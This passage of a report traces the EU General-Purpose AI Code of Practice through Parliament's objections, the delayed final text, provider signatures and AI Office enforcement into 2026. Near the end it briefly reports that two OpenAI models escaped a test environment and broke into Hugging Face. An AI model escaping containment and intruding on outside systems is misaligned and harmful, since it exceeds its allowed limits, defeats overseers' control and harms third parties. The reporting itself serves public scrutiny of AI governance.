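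The IMCO session on 28 April was more confrontational. Benifei told the committee that the draft was weakening obligations on transparency, copyright and fundamental rights "under industry pressure". Szczepanski (2025) reported in *Brando Benifei believes that the Commission is not respecting the legislator's wishes* that Benifei blamed the Commission for lightening developers' obligations and wanted the draft substantially revised before publication. Neither account includes any evidence he may have offered about the industry's influence.

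Other members disagreed about the remedy, with some warning that overregulation could hurt competitiveness and others stressing the need to protect people from discrimination and disinformation. The newsletter does not give their names or political groups. The split shows that Benifei was not speaking for a united committee, even though the letter of 25 March had signatories from four groups.

The European Parliament's *Order of Business* (2025) scheduled an "exchange of views with the Commission" on the Code right after the working group's report. It names no official, and neither published account mentions an answer. Commission Executive Vice-President Teresa Ribera attended the same meeting for the previous item, on the Digital Markets Act, but nothing indicates that she stayed to discuss the Code. The Commission's response to Benifei's accusation, made four days before the Code's legal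 deadline, is therefore unknown.

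## The missed deadline and the final text

### The deadline of 2 May

Article 56(9) of the AI Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. Companies would then have had three months to prepare before their duties began on 2 August. The Code came out on 10 July, which left them 23 days.

Missing the May deadline by two months carried no penalty, but if there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could lay down common rules for providers in an implementing act. Those rules would have bound every provider, whereas signing the Code was voluntary.

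Stieffatre reported in *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* that, around the deadline, several sources expected the Code "before August", but the Commission had not given participants a date. She described opposition to the text from all sides. Besides the complaints from members of Parliament and industry associations, large technology companies were lobbying hard against it, and the US mission to the EU had called for its withdrawal. Her article quotes no explanation from the Commission.

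These disputes probably slowed the work, but the timetable was already tight. The AI Office spent two of the nine months recruiting participants, and the third draft came out about three weeks later than planned. After comments on that draft closed, the drafters had a month to settle their most contested text. Some members also cared more about the content than the date. In late April, for example, Benifei called for a substantial revision.

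### Talk of pausing the Act

By June, it was unclear both when the Code would appear and whether the rules behind it would apply on time. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice* that the Commission was pressing ahead with the Code even though a pause, or "stop the clock", was now formally under discussion. The Commission planned to publish the Code in the first week of July, together with guidelines on which models the rules cover and a template for summarising training data.

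More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral, then asked for a two-year postponement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EU Unveils AI Code of Practice to Help Businesses Comply*, they wanted time to simplify "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". The Commission refused to move the legal deadlines. But in July it said the date for implementing the Code was open to discussion and suggested the end of 2025, as Marcelin and Apraxine noted.

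The delay strengthened the case for a pause, because companies could argue that they were being asked to follow rules that had no official guidance yet. But the Code was voluntary, and the duties themselves had been in the Act since 2024. A provider could begin documenting its models without the Code's final wording, though it was harder to decide how much testing would be enough.

On 3 July the AI Office held a final plenary for nearly a thousand participants. It presented the Code and the guidelines but had not yet published either, as Szczepanski (2025) reported in *AI Act*.

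### The working group's meetings of 30 April and 17 June

The working group met twice between the IMCO debate in late April and the publication of the Code. It met on 30 April, two days before the deadline, and on 17 June, during the AI Office's negotiations with providers over the final text. Given the timing, both meetings probably covered the Code, but no published agenda or account confirms this, and nobody has documented who attended for the Commission.

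The European Parliament lists a recording of a co-chair's report on the two meetings but does not describe what the co-chair said. This was probably the report scheduled for IMCO on 25 June. The European Parliament's *Draft agenda* (2025) for that day names Benifei as the speaker. He can have had only a few minutes, because the 90-minute slot also included reports on green advertising claims, the Digital Markets Act and two delegation visits, followed by work on two other files.

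Writing for Parliament's research service, Marcelin and Apraxine reported that, according to the co-chairs, the group had also discussed upcoming guidelines and how the AI Act interacts with other EU laws. They gave no dates, so these discussions could equally have taken place at earlier meetings.

### Who saw the final text

On 9 July, the day before publication, members from four political groups challenged the Commission over late changes to the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, described their text as a series of written questions. The members objected to the "last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency, and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk.

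In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews names five of the members: Benifei, McNamara, Voss, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak. McNamara had not signed the March letter, but he had now joined the objection, so both co-chairs were objecting in public, although not on behalf of the working group. The members asked how the Commission could consider due process safeguarded if it had not consulted Parliament on such significant changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

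One of the drafters of the copyright chapter has since written that Parliament was consulted in every iteration of the drafting. That is compatible with the members' complaint. The working group had a chance to discuss the text in each round, but the members object to specific changes made at the end, after the last such discussion. If that discussion took place on 17 June, the text was still changing. Neither side was neutral, and the documents that could settle the matter, such as the late versions of the Code and the dates on which people received them, are not public.

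The claim about providers was second-hand, as the word "reportedly" shows, but it has some support. Bertuzzi had written on 10 June that the Commission was holding bilateral talks with leading AI companies to win their support, and that the companies were still "in the dark" on copyright. STM's *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training content*, an update from an association of academic publishers, also reported that the AI Office had approached providers but had not yet disclosed the copyright measures. So in early June, providers were discussing the Code with the Office but had not seen all of it. They may have received the rest over the following month.

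### The case for meeting providers separately

The June talks again included separate workshops for providers, a practice that had caused friction since the start. Everyone else met the drafters mainly in four large plenaries, where only a few people could speak. The drafters were free to grant individual meetings to anyone who asked.

Article 56(3) gives this arrangement some legal basis, because it leaves everyone except providers in a supporting role. There are also practical reasons for it. Only providers have to carry out the duties and only they can sign the code, so a code that none of them accepted would have achieved little. They also know best how their models work and which tests are feasible.

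Civil society groups objected that the regulated companies had the best opportunity to shape the rules. A provider could tell the drafters in a workshop that a test was too expensive, and a consumer organisation that disagreed might learn of the argument only afterwards. The workshop minutes the Commission had promised participants reduced this problem, but nothing indicates that it also promised minutes of the bilateral talks in June. On publication day, Virkkunen promoted the Code to providers as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to Andrews.

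Article 56(3) explains why providers might help to write a code, but not why they should see the finished text before the legislature does, so it does little to answer the members' complaint. Still, Parliament has no formal role in a code, so the members could appeal only to fair procedure.

### Which risks providers must assess

The final safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, keeps the third draft's four mandatory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It does not restore discrimination or threats to democracy to that list.

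What changed was the treatment of the risks that the third draft had left to Appendix 1.2. Under the final text, every signatory must go through a set procedure for each model:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could arise from the model and be systemic, working from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
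3. It decides which of them are systemic, and adds the four mandatory risks whatever the result.

The five types follow the Act's definition of systemic risk. The chapter gives examples to consider, including discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material.

Under the third draft, the provider whose model ranks job applicants with foreign names lower could treat discrimination as optional. The final text requires the provider to consider fundamental rights at the outset and to describe in its report to the AI Office how it identified risks. The provider can still conclude in the third step that the bias is not systemic, because the text retains the condition that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. The members gained a requirement that providers look for risks to rights, but a provider may still not test for any of them.

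In July 2026, when it announced the start of enforcement, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control as risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### What providers must publish

The safety chapter centres on two documents. A provider's framework sets out its general policy for managing systemic risk, including the levels of risk it will accept. A model report describes how the provider applied that policy to a particular model. The AI Office receives both, and the dispute in July was about how much of them the public would see.

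The third draft had a separate commitment on public transparency, under which signatories would publish information relevant to public understanding of systemic risks where necessary to assess or mitigate those risks. In the final text, publication is one measure within a broader commitment on documentation. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report, but only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, they do not have to publish a summary of its report.

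| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | Four listed risks | The same four |
| Risks to fundamental rights and democracy | On a list for "potential consideration" | Must be considered when identifying risks; assessed further if found to be systemic |
| Publication of safety information | Separate commitment, where necessary for assessing or mitigating risk | Summaries only, under the same condition, with an exemption for similarly safe models |

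The published text still provides for some transparency, so "removal" was too strong a word. The members were writing a day before publication and may have been comparing unpublished versions. Two days earlier, a coalition of civil society organisations and academics had said more mildly that the final version had "limited" public transparency. According to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025), the coalition argued that publishing risk-management documents was fully in line with the Act.

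The Act does not settle the point, because Article 53 requires a public summary of training content but Article 55 has no similar requirement for safety assessments. Companies can fairly argue that a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But a summary gives outside researchers little evidence for checking a provider's safety claims, and the provider first judges whether it needs to publish one at all, so most of the checking is left to the AI Office.

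### From objection to welcome in a week

On 16 July, co-chairs Benifei and McNamara welcomed the Code in a joint statement. They called it a "compromise that retains core protections" despite heavy lobbying, time pressure and geopolitical tensions, according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). CADE reported that they thought the Code balanced the concerns of industry and civil society, and that they urged every provider to sign and apply it in full.

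They had not necessarily changed their minds, since the questions of 9 July concerned late changes and how the Commission had handled them, whereas the statement judged the Code as a whole. The Code had improved since the third draft on the subject that Benifei had pursued since February. He told Andrews that he and a fellow negotiator had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

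Publication on 10 July had also changed the co-chairs' situation. Before then, public criticism might still have altered the text. Afterwards the open question was whether companies would sign, and a hostile statement from the co-chairs would have given reluctant providers an excuse not to. Benifei cited the drafters' concessions as a reason to sign, arguing that providers had obtained so much that they had "no excuse not to uphold the Code". Neither co-chair has explained the sequence this way, but the explanation fits what they said on both occasions.

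The co-chairs still had reservations. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that they welcomed a "first level of protection" but feared for its implementation, and CADE reported that they warned against efforts to dilute the Code. Voss, who was not a co-chair and did not have to agree on a joint statement, was less conciliatory. He wrote on LinkedIn that the group of members still believed the Code narrowed the scope of the Act and created legal uncertainty.

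### Industry's verdict

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, said that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" (IPWatchdog, *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions*, 2025). Its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, told Andrews that the text was overly prescriptive and went beyond the Act. He accepted that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures but thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse.

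Providers had waited longest to see the copyright part, which gave neither them nor rightsholders the rule they wanted. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls and to obey robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated programs may collect from a website. They must also respect other suitable machine-readable signals. Marcelin and Apraxine explained that rightsholders consider robots.txt inadequate because it was not designed for reserving rights, but have not agreed on a replacement.

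Industry was divided. Marcelin and Apraxine also found that representatives of some large technology companies welcomed the final changes, while civil society groups acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied. Complaints from both industry and civil society make it hard to describe the final text as simply the industry's version, though they do not prove that the drafters struck the right balance.

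### Signatures and enforcement

The official assessment of 1 August 2025 was favourable, and twenty-six companies signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Mistral also signed, although it had just asked for a two-year delay to the rules. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

For the first year, the AI Office could not punish providers that broke the rules. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Office can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information.

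The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. No fine under these powers had been reported by early December 2026.

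### Parliament's scrutiny since July 2025

Individual members have pressed the AI Office to go further. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and called on the Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). According to the same newsletter, enforcement is difficult because the Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

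In November two other members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined civil society organisations in urging EU leaders to enforce the Code in full. According to Uuk, the signatories warned that its most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. That capacity is more important because the limits on publication mean outsiders see only summaries.

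Judging by its published activities, the working group has moved on to other subjects. The European Parliament lists reports to committee in September and December 2025 and February 2026. The session with Sioli in February 2026 covered the labelling code and the proposal to amend the Act. In April 2026 the co-chairs discussed regulatory test environments with national parliamentarians, according to Keuten. No session on how companies are applying the GPAI Code has been announced or reported.

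The AI Office and the signatories, by contrast, have a regular forum for that subject, the Signatory Taskforce. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how information about models in everyday use could improve risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The Code is expected to be reviewed at least every two years, so the first review would be in 2027.
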